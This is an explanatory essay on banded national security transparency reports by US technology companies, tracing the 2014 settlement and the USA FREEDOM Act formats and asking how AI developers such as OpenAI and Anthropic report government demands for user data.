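# Banded national security transparency reports as a model for AI developers

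## How technology companies came to publish counts of secret government demands

Google, Microsoft and other US technology companies periodically publish transparency reports on how often governments demand their customers' data and how the companies respond. The reports can give exact figures for ordinary criminal investigations, but only ranges, or bands, for secret national security investigations. A company may report that it received between 0 and 249 such demands in half a year, and a reader cannot tell whether it received 3 or 240. The bands come from a 2013 dispute between five companies and the US government. The two sides settled in January 2014, and Congress wrote a version of the settlement into law in 2015.

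### The demands and the gag

The bands cover two families of demand. A national security letter (NSL) is a written demand for customer records that the FBI issues on its own authority, without a judge. Five statutes authorise such letters. The one that matters most to technology companies lets the FBI ask a communications provider for a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, but not for the contents of messages. A senior official at headquarters, or the head of a field office, has to certify that the records are relevant to an investigation into international terrorism or foreign spying. Before the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 the test was stricter, because the records had to concern a foreign power or its agent. Use of the letters then grew quickly. The Justice Department's inspector general counted 8,500 requests in 2000 and 47,000 in 2005, and found that the FBI had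 broken the statutes and its own policies along the way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations*. (One letter can contain several requests, so these are not counts of letters.)

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 allows broader demands. The government can seek an order against a provider from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret. Some orders compel the contents of communications, such as the text of an email, while others compel only non-content data, such as business records or a log of who contacted whom. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence can also issue FISA directives to a provider themselves, under procedures the court has reviewed, to collect the communications of foreigners abroad. In its first report after the settlement,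 Microsoft counted directives as demands for content, together with surveillance orders and search warrants.

Both families usually come with a nondisclosure requirement, or gag. The FBI imposes the gag on an NSL by certifying that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's physical safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. Without the FBI's permission, the company may then tell only a lawyer and the employees it needs to comply. The gag covers even the letter's existence. A company that breaks it risks punishment for contempt of court, and a person who breaks it knowingly and with intent to obstruct an investigation risks up to five years in prison.

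Courts have ruled against this gag. In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York held that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, required the government to go before a judge itself when a recipient objected to the gag. In March 2013 a district court in California went further and struck down the communications statute, though it suspended its ruling pending appeal, as the Congressional Research Service recounts.

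A FISA gag, by contrast, comes from the order itself, which directs the provider to help in "a manner that will protect the secrecy of the acquisition" and to keep its records under security procedures that the government approves. Those words plainly cover the name of a surveillance target. It is much less clear whether they also cover a number, such as how many orders a company received in a year, and this became the main legal question in 2013.

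### Bands for national security letters

In March 2013, with written confirmation from the FBI, Google became the first company to include national security letters (NSLs) in its transparency report. It gave the numbers as ranges because the FBI, the Justice Department and other agencies worried that exact numbers might reveal something about investigations, according to Google's *Transparency Report* announcement. Google received 0-999 letters in every year since 2009, and in most of those years the letters named between 1,000 and 2,000 users, according to The Next Web's *Google now says how many National Security Letter requests it gets* (2013).

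Microsoft followed on 21 March, reporting 0-999 national security letters for 2009 and 2012, and 1,000-1,999 for 2010 and 2011 (AFP, *Microsoft releases data on government requests*, 2013). The same day, the company could give exact figures for law enforcement requests. *Microsoft Releases 2012 Law Enforcement Requests Report*, by Microsoft's general counsel (Smith, 2013), lists 75,378 requests worldwide in 2012, potentially affecting 137,424 accounts.

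The arrangement was modest. It depended on the FBI's consent, had no statutory basis, and did not cover FISA demands. In a post on the new figures, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, credited Google with shedding "some limited light" on the letters.

### The Snowden disclosures and the request to say more

On 6 June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, using documents leaked by the former National Security Agency contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the agency could tap directly into the servers of Google and other internet companies. The companies denied it. The most persuasive denial would have been a count of the government demands they had received, but the government's position was that they could not publish one.

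On 11 June, Google's chief legal officer published an open letter to the Attorney General and the director of the FBI, *Asking the U.S. government to allow Google to publish more national security request data* (Drummond, 2013). Drummond argued that secrecy about the number of FISA requests was feeding the speculation, and that publishing NSL counts in ranges had caused no harm in the months since Google began doing so.

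The government refused to let Google publish FISA totals separately, but within days it offered to let companies include FISA demands in a single total with all other warrants, subpoenas and orders from federal, state and local agencies. Microsoft (2013) accepted the offer on 14 June and reported between 6,000 and 7,000 demands for the second half of 2012, affecting between 31,000 and 32,000 consumer accounts. In the same post, it complained, fairly, that this fell short of what the public needed. The total set an upper limit on the scale of surveillance through formal demands, which countered the wildest rumours, but readers could not tell whether ten or a thousand of those demands concerned national security.

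That summer, a company's only alternative to the mixed total was to keep publishing exact counts of criminal requests and banded counts of NSLs, while publishing nothing about FISA.

### Five companies go to court

Google sued in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court on 18 June, and Microsoft did the same a day later. Their initial requests were modest. In its first motion, Google (2013) asked to publish the total number of FISA requests it received and the total number of users or accounts they covered, each as a range of 1,000 starting from zero, as it already did for NSLs.

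The two sides negotiated through the summer, and the court extended the government's reply deadline six times. On 29 August the government announced that it would publish annual totals for the whole country, from which customers could learn very little about any one company. Microsoft's *Standing together for greater transparency* (2013) called the move a good start, announced that the talks had failed, and made a new demand for figures that separated requests for content from requests for account details alone.

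After failing to win approval for a narrower disclosure, the companies asked for a broader one. In its amended motion of 9 September, Google (2013) sought permission to publish the number of requests it received under each legal authority, using the categories the government had just adopted for its national totals. Yahoo and Facebook filed similar motions the same day and LinkedIn followed on 17 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Apple, Dropbox, civil liberties groups and many news organisations filed or sought to file supporting briefs, according to the docket in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Misc. 13-03*.

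The companies argued that the secrecy clause in a FISA order protects particular targets and that a total count of orders reveals none of them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Response of the United States to Motions for Declaratory Judgment* (2013), filed on 30 September, argued that the clause also protects the methods and reach of surveillance, and that company-by-company figures would show adversaries which services to avoid. It also said that the FBI had classified the figures as Secret. Google had told the court three weeks earlier that nobody had classified them.

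No judge ruled on the dispute. A government shutdown halted the case in October, the companies moved to strike the parts of the government's reply that only the court could read, and both sides then asked for a further pause. In December, while the case was still unresolved, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended letting companies publish how many of these demands they received. Obama addressed the issue in a speech on 17 January 2014, and the government relented ten days later.

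### The letter of 27 January 2014

The settlement was a four-page letter from Deputy Attorney General James Cole to the general counsels of the five companies. The government filed it in court with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2014). The letter let each company choose between two ways of reporting.

| | Option One | Option Two |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal demands | Exact numbers | Exact numbers |
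| NSLs | Separate figure, bands of 1,000 | Combined with all FISA orders in a single figure, bands of 250 |
| FISA orders for content | Separate figure, bands of 1,000 | In the combined figure |
| FISA orders for non-content | Separate figure, bands of 1,000 | In the combined figure |
| Customers concerned | A separate figure for each of the three categories, bands of 1,000 | One combined figure, bands of 250 |
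| Delay | Six months for FISA figures; two years for a "New Capability Order" | None stated |

For FISA orders, the row on customers counts "selectors", which are the email addresses, account names or other identifiers that a demand targets. A company must choose between giving more detail about the type of demand and giving a narrower range for the total.

Because of the six-month delay, a report published on 1 July 2015 could cover FISA orders only up to 31 December 2014.

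The two-year delay applies to the first FISA order a company receives for a particular platform, product or service, if the government designates it a New Capability Order. The worry was that a change in the figures might reveal that the government had begun collecting from a service people had thought was out of its reach. For example, a messaging company might receive its first FISA order in October 2014, targeting 3,000 accounts. Under the ordinary delay, its July 2015 report would jump from 0-999 selectors to 3,000-3,999, revealing the new collection. Under the longer delay, the jump would not appear until January 2017. If the order had targeted only 300 accounts, the company would have reported 0-999 in either case, so the longer delay would have hidden nothing more.

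The longer delay did not apply to an upgrade of a service that FISA orders had already covered. A company could warn readers that its figures might or might not omit delayed orders, as long as it did not reveal whether any existed.

### What each side got

The companies got more than Google had requested in its first motion. Google had wanted to publish two FISA figures in bands of 1,000, and Option One allowed four in bands of the same width, with content and non-content demands counted separately. It also imposed the delays, which Google had not proposed. But the companies got much less than the September motions had sought, since they could not publish exact numbers or a breakdown by legal authority.

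The companies also gave up the chance of a ruling that the First Amendment protects such figures. They dismissed their suits "without prejudice", which left them free to sue again but set no precedent. The government claimed that the letter set the limits for "other similarly situated companies" as well as for the five that had negotiated it. Twitter, which was not one of the five, later sued over those limits.

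The government agreed to let the public see FISA figures for individual companies, which it had told the court in September would do serious harm. In a joint statement, in ODNI's *General Eric Holder on New Reporting Methods for National Security Orders* (2014), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence said the data had been "properly classified until today". They explained in the rest of that sentence, which SlashGear's *DOJ Statement* reproduces, that the public interest in disclosure "now outweighs" the security concerns.

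Seven months of public anger, followed by an instruction from the President, explain the government's change of position better than the new delays do. The delays partly addressed the worry about newly covered services, but the bands were the ones Google had proposed in June, which the government had refused then. Anyone designing a similar report should remember this when an agency insists that a figure is too dangerous to publish, because that judgement weighs harm against public interest and can change.

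The five companies' joint statement, in Microsoft's *Response to US Government Announcement on Increased Transparency Regarding National Security Orders* (2014), called the deal "a very positive step" and promised to keep pressing Congress. Microsoft soon published its first figures under Option One. For the first half of 2013 it reported 0-999 FISA orders for content, relating to between 15,000 and 15,999 accounts, which it noted was a tiny share of its hundreds of millions of customers. Google's *Shedding some light on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) requests* put more emphasis on what was missing and asked for legislation that would let it publish precise numbers promptly.

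Some critics outside the companies told Common Dreams (2014) that the change fell far short of real surveillance reform. They were right, though the companies' lawsuits had never sought such reform. Two narrower objections matter more to someone designing a report. EFF noted that neither option let a company state that it had received no NSLs, since the lowest band starts at zero and runs to 249 or 999. *Clapper and Holder Remind Us Disclosure Mostly Pertains to Targets* (2014), a post on the surveillance law blog emptywheel, pointed out that most of the figures cover only accounts "targeted". If an order aimed at one account also sweeps in the messages of a thousand other people, the published figure counts only the one account. The only exception the post found was the NSL line of Option One, where the letter's wording was accounts "affected".

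### From letter to statute

The executive branch had granted permission by letter and could withdraw it the same way. Congress removed that risk with the *USA FREEDOM Act of 2015*, which became law on 2 June 2015. Section 603 gives anyone under an NSL or FISA gag a statutory right to publish banded figures, in any one of four formats with bands of 1,000, 500, 250 or 100. It shortens the two-year delay for newly covered services to 540 days, and it lets the government and a company agree on another form of publication. It also changes the wording that the blog post had singled out, so the NSL line now counts selectors "targeted", like all the others.

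The Act also requires the government to publish national totals every year. If a company that has received an NSL asks for judicial review of its gag, the government must apply to a court within 30 days. The Act also required the Attorney General to adopt procedures for periodically reviewing NSL gags and lifting those that the facts no longer support.

An AI developer that receives an NSL or a FISA order for a user's data can use these formats like any other company, because the Act applies to any "person" under such a gag. But section 603 doesn't cover three other kinds of dealings that a developer may have with government. The developer may have contracts, some of them classified, to supply its models to government agencies. It may agree in writing to let a particular agency do things that its usage policy, the published rules for customers, forbids for everyone else. And it may receive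 government orders or requests about a model's release, safeguards or testing, or about the government's access to the model. Could a developer publish counts of these contracts, exceptions and demands in bands, as Google and Microsoft do with NSLs?

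## The four formats US law allows, and how to choose one

Section 1874 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code now gives the right to publish banded figures to any "person subject to a nondisclosure requirement" that came with an NSL, a FISA order or a FISA directive. Publishing is optional, but a company that publishes must pick one of four formats, which differ in the width of the bands, the number of separate figures and the age of the data.

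| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Format 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band width | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 100 |
| Lowest band | 0-999 | 0-499 | 0-249 | 0-99 |
| Figures | Six: demands and selectors, each split into NSLs, FISA content and FISA non-content | The same six | Two: all demands, all selectors | The same two |
| Frequency | Twice a year | Twice a year | Twice a year | Once a year |
| Period for NSLs | Previous 180 days | Previous 180 days | Previous 180 days | One year, ending at least a year before publication |
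| Period for FISA | 180 days, ending at least 180 days before publication | As format 1 | Previous 180 days | As for NSLs |
| Extra wait for a newly targeted product | 540 days, FISA only | 540 days, FISA only | None | None |

### What goes into each figure

In formats 1 and 2, the content line combines FISA court orders and directives, while NSLs and non-content orders each have their own line. In formats 3 and 4, a company adds up all the national security demands it received. A company can publish exact counts of ordinary criminal demands alongside any of the four formats, because section 1874 covers only national security demands that carry a gag.

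Congress left some questions about counting open. The formats cover demands "with which the person was required to comply", but the individual lines count demands "received". If the FBI withdraws an NSL after the company objects, the company has received it but arguably never had to comply with it, so it is unclear whether to count it. Section 1874 also has no rule on whether format 3 counts an email address once or twice when an NSL and a FISA order both target it in the same half-year. A company can deal with both problems by choosing a rule for each and printing it next to the figures.

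In Format 1, the line for non-content selectors ends in a list of three FISA authorities, which could mean three separate figures or could describe what a single figure includes. The ambiguity matters little now because two of the three entries refer to business-records provisions that lapsed in March 2020.

### How old the figures are

If a company that reports by calendar half-year receives a FISA order on 1 March 2026, it can count the order in a report on 1 July 2026 under format 3. Under formats 1 and 2, it has to wait until about 1 January 2027. Under format 4, it has to wait until about 1 January 2028, because the whole of 2026 must be at least a year in the past.

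Formats 1 and 2 also combine two different half-years in one report. A report of 1 July 2026 would give NSLs for the first half of 2026 and FISA demands for the second half of 2025. Adding the lines together therefore doesn't give a total for any single period.

The 180-day periods are also slightly awkward, because two of them leave five days of an ordinary year uncovered. Anyone designing a new kind of report would do better to write "calendar half-year".

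### The 540-day wait for a new product

Under the extra delay in formats 1 and 2, a company must leave the first FISA order or directive for a platform, product or service out of its reports until 540 days after receiving it. The delay doesn't apply to NSLs or to orders for an "enhancement to or iteration of" an existing public product. The messaging company in the earlier example, whose first order targeted 3,000 accounts in October 2014, would have shown the jump in July 2016 under this rule instead of January 2017.

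The wait is shorter than the letter's two years, but it covers more orders. Congress dropped the designation that the Office of the Deputy Attorney General (2014) had required, so the wait now applies automatically, even to a first order that targets one account and is unlikely to change the reported band. The section also contains no test for what counts as a new product, which leaves the company to judge. A voice mode added to an AI developer's chatbot is probably an iteration of an existing product, but a separate coding tool built on the same model is harder to classify.

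On a literal reading, a second order for the same product is subject only to the ordinary delay, because the longer delay applies only to the first. Readers may therefore learn of the second order before the first.

It is also unclear which report should include the first order once the 540 days are over, because the current report will then cover a later half-year. The company could add the order to the current figure, as the letter's example did, or revise the earlier figure. Revising would make the series more accurate, but a visible change would also reveal when the new collection began.

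Formats 3 and 4 have no such rule. If the messaging company used format 3 and had received nothing else, its reported band for selectors would go from 0-249 to 3,000-3,249 in the next report. Perhaps Congress thought that a single combined figure would hide the source of an increase. That works for a small order, but when a company with one product reports a jump of that size, everyone can tell that it received a large order. Format 4's built-in delay partly makes up for the missing rule, although an order from late December could still appear in a report little more than a year later.

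### Agreeing on another form

Subsection (c) allows the government and any person to agree on publication in another "time, form, or manner". A company could in principle negotiate exact counts, reporting by calendar half-year, or a separate line for each legal authority.

A company cannot force an agency to allow anything beyond the four formats. The subsection names no official to ask, sets no deadline for a reply and provides no appeal. It is still useful in practice, because an agency cannot refuse a request on the ground that the four formats are the only lawful ones.

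### What changed after 2014, and what did not change in 2026

Formats 1 and 3 are the letter's two options with modest edits. Formats 2 and 4 were new in 2015. Format 2 made format 1 almost pointless because it covers the same six figures for the same periods in bands half as wide. The 2015 law left out one useful part of the letter, the express permission to warn readers about delayed orders.

Congress has hardly touched the provision since. The only amendment, in 2018, inserted a comma and deleted two stray words.

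The 2026 fight over section 702 of FISA, the authority behind FISA directives, might have changed that. Congress postponed the section's expiry twice in April, first to the end of the month in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-84* (2026) and then to 12 June in U.S. Congress' *S.4465* (2026), which only changes dates. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June along with the rest of FISA's title VII, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The reporting provision survived because it is in title VI.

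Companies can also keep counting section 702 directives for now, because title VII still governs those already in force. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection under existing court orders may continue until 17 March 2027. If Congress has not renewed the authority by then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. A company's count of FISA orders could then rise while its count of selectors fell, and a reader who looked only at orders would wrongly conclude that surveillance had grown.

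Renewal of section 702 was still contested in late November. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrives. Senator Ron Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms. His narrower bill, *S. 4738* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would restrict searches of the collected data but would not change company reporting.

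Wyden's larger bill, the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), would replace formats 1, 2 and 3 with a single half-yearly format. Companies would report in bands of 200, starting at 1-200 instead of zero, and give exact numbers above 1,000. The bill would also split the FISA figures by legal authority and let a company state, for each authority, whether it had received any demand. Format 4 and the 540-day wait would stay. Readers would lose format 3, which is now the only way to publish FISA counts without a delay of at least six months. Companies could publish the new yes-or-no statements promptly, but not the counts.

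### One company, four reports

The table compares the formats for a hypothetical company, showing its half-yearly reports in formats 1 to 3 and its annual report in format 4. In each half-year, the company receives 30 NSLs targeting 45 selectors, 12 FISA content orders targeting 620, and 3 non-content orders targeting 5. No selector appears more than once in the year.

| | True number | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Format 4 |
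|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSLs | 30 | 0-999 | 0-499 | | |
| NSL selectors | 45 | 0-999 | 0-499 | | |
| FISA content orders | 12 | 0-999 | 0-499 | | |
| FISA content selectors | 620 | 0-999 | 500-999 | | |
| FISA non-content orders | 3 | 0-999 | 0-499 | | |
| FISA non-content selectors | 5 | 0-999 | 0-499 | | |
| All demands | 45 (90 a year) | | | 0-249 | 0-99 |
| All selectors | 670 (1,340 a year) | | | 500-749 | 1,300-1,399 |

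Format 1 is useless to this company's customers. The report would show the same band six times, and a company that had received one NSL and nothing else would publish an identical report.

The one informative line in format 2 is important because it shows customers that the government sought the contents of at least 500 accounts or other selectors. Format 3 shows only that the total number of selectors was at least 500, and all of them might have come from NSLs, which cannot be used to obtain the contents of messages.

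Separate categories make the total much harder to estimate, though, because each line has its own band and the uncertainties add up. A reader who wants the year's totals can add the lowest and highest possible values from every line:

| | True number | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Format 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands in the year | 90 | 0-5,994 | 0-2,994 | 0-498 | 0-99 |
| Selectors in the year | 1,340 | 0-5,994 | 1,000-3,994 | 1,000-1,498 | 1,300-1,399 |

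For selectors, the range in format 2 is about 30 times as wide as the range in format 4. But format 4 figures are older when they are published. The figure for 2026 comes out around the start of 2028, when format 3 users will already have published figures for the second half of 2027.

Narrow bands also make changes easier to see. The company's content selectors would have to rise by 380, from 620 to 1,000, before format 2 showed any increase. A rise of 80 in a half-year would change the band reported in format 3, and a rise of 60 over a year would change the band reported in format 4. These thresholds depend on where a number lies in its band. If the company had started with 995 content selectors, five more would have changed the band reported in format 2, and readers might have mistaken a trivial change for a large one.

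Wyden's proposed format would put the 620 content selectors at 601-800, before any split by authority, and the other five lines at 1-200, a clear improvement on format 2. The change would be more striking for big companies. A company with 15,400 selectors would publish that exact number, while one with 40 could report only 1-200, presumably because a large total reveals little about any single investigation.

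Section 1874 allows a company to use only "one of" the present formats for the same demands. In the example, format 2 puts content selectors at 500 or more, and format 3 puts all selectors at 749 or fewer. If the company published both, readers could work out that there were between 500 and 749 content selectors and at most 249 selectors for NSLs and non-content orders combined. Neither report gives those limits alone. Readers can make similar deductions in any banded scheme where figures overlap, so a designer has to check what all the published tables reveal together.

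### Which company should use which format

A company should first convert its own numbers into all four formats, as above, and see which lines fall above the lowest band.

Format 2 suits a large provider with at least 500 selectors in one of the three categories. The width of the band hardly matters for a very large provider. Microsoft reported 15,000-15,999 accounts for the first half of 2013, so the band was only about 6 per cent of the figure, and a band of 500 would have been about 3 per cent. Such a company loses little precision by separating its categories, and its readers learn how many demands were for content. If all six numbers are below 500, there is no good reason to choose format 2, because every line will read 0-499.

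Format 4 suits a small company that receives a low and steady number of demands. The company can tell customers that it received fewer than 100 in a year, while the lowest band in format 3 is fewer than 250 in each half-year. The 0-99 band is still a poor description of four or five demands a year, but no other format has a lower ceiling.

A fast-growing company should be wary of format 4. Suppose the 90 demands of 2026 triple each year, to 270 in 2027 and 810 in 2028. At the start of 2028, the company would truthfully publish 0-99 while on course to receive 810 demands that year. Format 3 would serve its customers better despite its wider bands. If the 810 demands were spread evenly over the year, the 405 from the first half would appear as 250-499 in July 2028. Many AI developers are growing quickly, so they should compare formats 3 and 4 first.

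Format 1 is hard to recommend to anyone, even a company that has published bands of 1,000 since 2014 and wants readers to be able to compare one year with the next. Each band of 1,000 splits exactly into two of format 2's bands of 500, so readers can convert the new figures back into the old bands themselves.

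## What the published bands tell a reader

A reader can learn a good deal from the number of accounts in these reports, but very little from the number of orders. This was already clear from the first reports, which came out within about a week of the January 2014 settlement.

Robertson's *Microsoft, Google, Yahoo, and others release government data request details* collects the figures for the first half of 2013. Microsoft, Google, Yahoo and Facebook chose to report separate categories in bands of 1,000. All four reported 0-999 NSLs, 0-999 FISA orders for content and 0-999 for non-content. But the content orders covered 30,000-30,999 accounts at Yahoo, 15,000-15,999 at Microsoft, 9,000-9,999 at Google and 5,000-5,999 at Facebook. Apple and LinkedIn chose the single combined figure, and each reported 0-249 demands concerning 0-249 accounts.

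IEEE Spectrum's *Internet Giants Disclose FISA Surveillance Requests For Customer Data* rightly called the counting of requests "essentially meaningless", because almost every company had received fewer than 1,000. The account figures, however, showed that the government had targeted at least five times as many accounts at Yahoo as at Facebook. They also helped customers judge how large a share of accounts was affected. Stretch (2014), in *Facebook Releases New Data About National Security Requests*, recalled that government requests of every kind had concerned only a small fraction of 1 per cent of Facebook's accounts in the second half of 2012.

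### Ten years of account figures

Three companies' later reports show how far the numbers have moved since. The table gives the accounts covered by FISA demands for content, as Google, Apple and Microsoft's *US National Security Orders Report* list them. (The odd width of Microsoft's last band is in the original.)

| | First half of 2013 | First half of 2018 | First half of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
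| Google | 14,000-14,499 | 54,500-54,999 | 115,000-115,499 |
| Microsoft | 15,000-15,999 | 13,000-13,499 | 24,000-24,999 |
| Apple | 0-249 (all demands) | 13,500-13,999 | 50,500-50,999 |

Google and Microsoft had almost the same number of targeted accounts in 2013. Ten years later, Google had more than four times as many as Microsoft, and Apple, which had started in the lowest band, had also overtaken Microsoft. Google's figure reached 118,000-118,499 in the second half of 2023, and Apple's reached 75,500-75,999 in the first half of 2025.

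The non-content lines differ even more. Apple's rose from 7,500-7,999 accounts in the first half of 2018 to 62,500-62,999 in the first half of 2025, while Microsoft's has left the lowest band only once since 2011. A reader can learn something from this contrast about what the government seeks from each company, but not why the two differ.

The order counts are much less useful. Microsoft's have always been in the lowest band in every category. Google's content orders were in the 500-999 band from 2011 to 2018 and then dropped to 0-499 in 2019, while the number of accounts kept rising, from 63,000-63,499 to 69,500-69,999 in the next half-year. A reader who followed only the order counts would have concluded that surveillance of Google's users was shrinking. By late 2023 each content order covered at least 236 accounts on average (118,000 divided by 499), so a change of one order could affect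 many accounts or very few.

Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* explains that the company also reports in bands of 500, with the six-month delay for FISA. For ordinary requests, Meta publishes exact figures. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, it received 81,064 requests from US authorities in the first half of 2025, and 77.3 per cent of them came with an order not to tell the user. Meta may give an exact count of these secret demands, more than 62,000 in six months, so keeping a demand secret doesn't always require keeping the total secret.

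### Changes that come from the counting

Some of the largest changes in these series have nothing to do with surveillance. Apple reported 16,005-16,249 national security requests for the second half of 2017. For the next half-year it reported three lines totalling at most 1,497, an apparent fall of more than 90 per cent.

Apple counted each request until the end of 2017, and from 2018 it counted each order or letter, which may contain many requests. At the same time, it replaced the combined figure with separate categories. The number of accounts appears to have risen over the same months, from 8,009-8,249 to between 22,005 and 23,497, but an account subject to both a content and a non-content order may now count twice. Apple explains the change of unit above its table, but a reader who copied only the numbers into a chart would get the trends in both requests and accounts wrong.

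Companies also publish wrong figures. In September 2017, Google raised its account figure for the first half of 2013 from 9,500-9,999 to 14,000-14,499, so when the press compared companies in February 2014, it used a Google figure that was about a third too low. Google first reported 35,000-35,499 accounts for the second half of 2016, but its table now shows 27,500-27,999. These errors were nine and fifteen times the width of the band, respectively.

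Microsoft's best-known error, by contrast, was an overstatement. It reported 1,000-1,499 content orders for the first half of 2016, and BetaNews' *Microsoft transparency report reveals first National Security Letter* reported that FISA orders had doubled. Microsoft then issued a correction, and its table now shows 0-499. The number of accounts in the same report fell from 17,500-17,999 to 12,000-12,499, which should have made readers suspicious.

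Companies also count accounts differently. Microsoft counts accounts affected by orders received or still active during the half-year, so a year-long order can appear in two or three reports. Adding two half-years together would count many accounts twice. Apple counts only accounts for which it provided data. Neither company's figure is a count of people, because one person may have several accounts. Comparing a company with its own past is therefore much safer than comparing it with another company, if it has kept the same counting rules.

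Google's table gives 12-499 NSLs for the second half of 2015, where the statute's band would be 0-499. The FBI sometimes lifts the gag on an old letter, and Google then publishes the letter and raises the bottom of the range by one. Apple seems to do the same even when the band starts well above zero, which produces entries such as 2,512-2,999 accounts. Those entries are hard to interpret because, if the true number was at least 2,500, learning about 12 of the accounts does not raise the minimum to 2,512.

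### The government's own totals

The yearly national totals from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) are exact or nearly exact. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that the government had 349,823 targets under section 702 of FISA in 2025, up 20 per cent from 291,824 in 2024. Traditional FISA orders, for which a judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, are far rarer. The court issued 278 in 2025, with about 606 targets. The FBI issued between 8,865 and 11,158 NSLs each year from 2023 to 2025.

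These totals explain why the companies' order counts are so low. Section 702 does not require a separate court order for each target, and the court gave only two approvals under it in 2025.

They also let a reader work out how much of Google's figure comes from section 702, which neither source gives alone. In 2023 the traditional orders had about 759 targets nationwide. If every one of those people and groups had ten Google accounts, that would make 7,590 accounts, but Google reported at least 118,000 for the second half of the year. Even on this very generous assumption, section 702 must account for more than 90 per cent of Google's total.

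The same method works for NSLs. Google received 500-999 letters in each half of 2023, or between 1,000 and 1,998 over the year. Based on the FBI's totals, that is between about 9 and 23 per cent of all the letters in the country. Google also reported 2,000-2,499 accounts in each half-year, or between two and five accounts per letter. The FBI's letters averaged 3.2 requests for information each over the three years, which is at least consistent with Google's figures. This comparison is one of the few outside checks a reader can make on a company's report.

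Adding up all the companies' figures would not reproduce the national totals, however, because the government counts differently. ODNI gives the example of a man with email accounts at three providers. If the government seeks his records through one application, it counts one order and one target. Each provider would count one order and one selector, so their reports would add up to three of each. If the government later amends an order to add a newly discovered account, ODNI doesn't count the amendment, but the company may well have received another demand.

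The national report covers several things that a company doesn't know or may not publish. About 49 of the 606 targets of traditional orders in 2025 were US persons, a category that includes citizens and permanent residents. Prosecutors gave notice in six criminal cases that they meant to use certain FISA evidence. ODNI also reports that three orders for business records in 2025, with three targets, yielded 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, almost all belonging to people who had merely been in contact with a target. A company would report only the selectors targeted.

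But ODNI names no companies, so a customer of a particular email provider or AI developer still needs that company's own bands.

ODNI published its figures for 2025 in April 2026. A company that uses format 4 cannot publish its own band for 2025 until about the start of 2027. It's hard to see how publishing the company's band eight months earlier would do any harm that ODNI's figures had not already done.

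### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both report national security demands under the statute, and both reported the lowest band in each period described here. OpenAI reports half-yearly in bands of 250. It reported 0-249 demands affecting 0-249 accounts for July to December 2025, the same as for the first half of 2024. Anthropic reports annually in bands of 100. It reported 0-99 demands targeting 0-99 accounts for 2024, the same band as for 2023.

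The published bands don't show whether Anthropic receives fewer demands than OpenAI. In 2024 Anthropic might have received 90 and OpenAI two, or Anthropic none and OpenAI 240 in the first half-year alone, and both companies would have published the same bands. The upper limits of the bands, 99 and 249, come from the reporting formats the companies chose. The reports also cover different periods. OpenAI has published a band for late 2025, but Anthropic hasn't yet because of format 4's delay.

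Readers can learn more from the exact counts of ordinary requests, which come mostly from criminal investigators. Both developers count requests for content (including a user's prompts and the model's answers) separately from requests for non-content data. The table draws on the reports already mentioned and an earlier one from OpenAI.

| Requests received | OpenAI, second half of 2024 | OpenAI, second half of 2025 | Anthropic, second half of 2024 | Anthropic, second half of 2025 |
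|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 1 | 20 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 0 | 2 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 non-content requests, 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026. Non-content and content requests had each grown about elevenfold in 18 months. Investigators have evidently learned that chatbot accounts can hold useful evidence. Anthropic's requests began later and were far fewer. It received none in the first half of 2025 and 22 in the second half, along with seven requests to preserve data while the requesting agency obtained legal process.

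National security demands could also be growing this fast, and the bands would hide it. If OpenAI had received 20 of these demands in the second half of 2024, and they had then grown at the same rate as its non-content requests, it would have received about 218 in the first half of 2026. It would have reported the same band, 0-249, both times.

Even the exact figures can be hard to compare. OpenAI counts only the accounts for which it disclosed data, and it reported 307 for non-content requests in the second half of 2025. Anthropic's figure of 55 appears to cover every account named in the requests, including those for which it disclosed nothing. The share of requests that led to disclosure is a better basis for comparison. OpenAI provided data in response to 146 of 224 non-content requests (65 per cent) and Anthropic in response to 7 of 20 (35 per cent). Anthropic received so few requests,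 though, that a few badly drafted subpoenas could explain the difference.

Neither developer's report gives the number of users, so a reader cannot turn the counts into rates. Anthropic asks agencies to request business customers' data directly from those customers where possible. Demands made this way will not appear in any report unless the customer publishes one.

### AI products inside larger companies

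Google, Microsoft and Meta also run chatbots, but readers can't learn anything about those chatbots from the companies' national security figures. Google's table describes content as "Gmail messages, documents, photos, and videos", among other things, and doesn't give figures for individual products. The data from the 118,000 accounts may or may not include conversations with Google's Gemini. Microsoft's table doesn't separate figures by product either. Meta lists Facebook, Messenger, Instagram, WhatsApp and Oculus among the services its report covers but doesn't mention Meta AI.

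The published bands aren't broken down by product, partly because none of the statute's four formats includes such a breakdown. No similar restriction applies to ordinary criminal requests, and companies already publish some breakdowns of those. Google has reported requests for its enterprise cloud customers' data since 2020. Microsoft publishes a summary of demands for business customers' data, and in the one for the second half of 2025 it states that none of the disclosures described involved Dynamics 365, its business management software. A similar statement about Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, would be easy to write and would interest many more people.

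A user of ChatGPT or Claude can learn more about government demands than a user of Gemini, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI.

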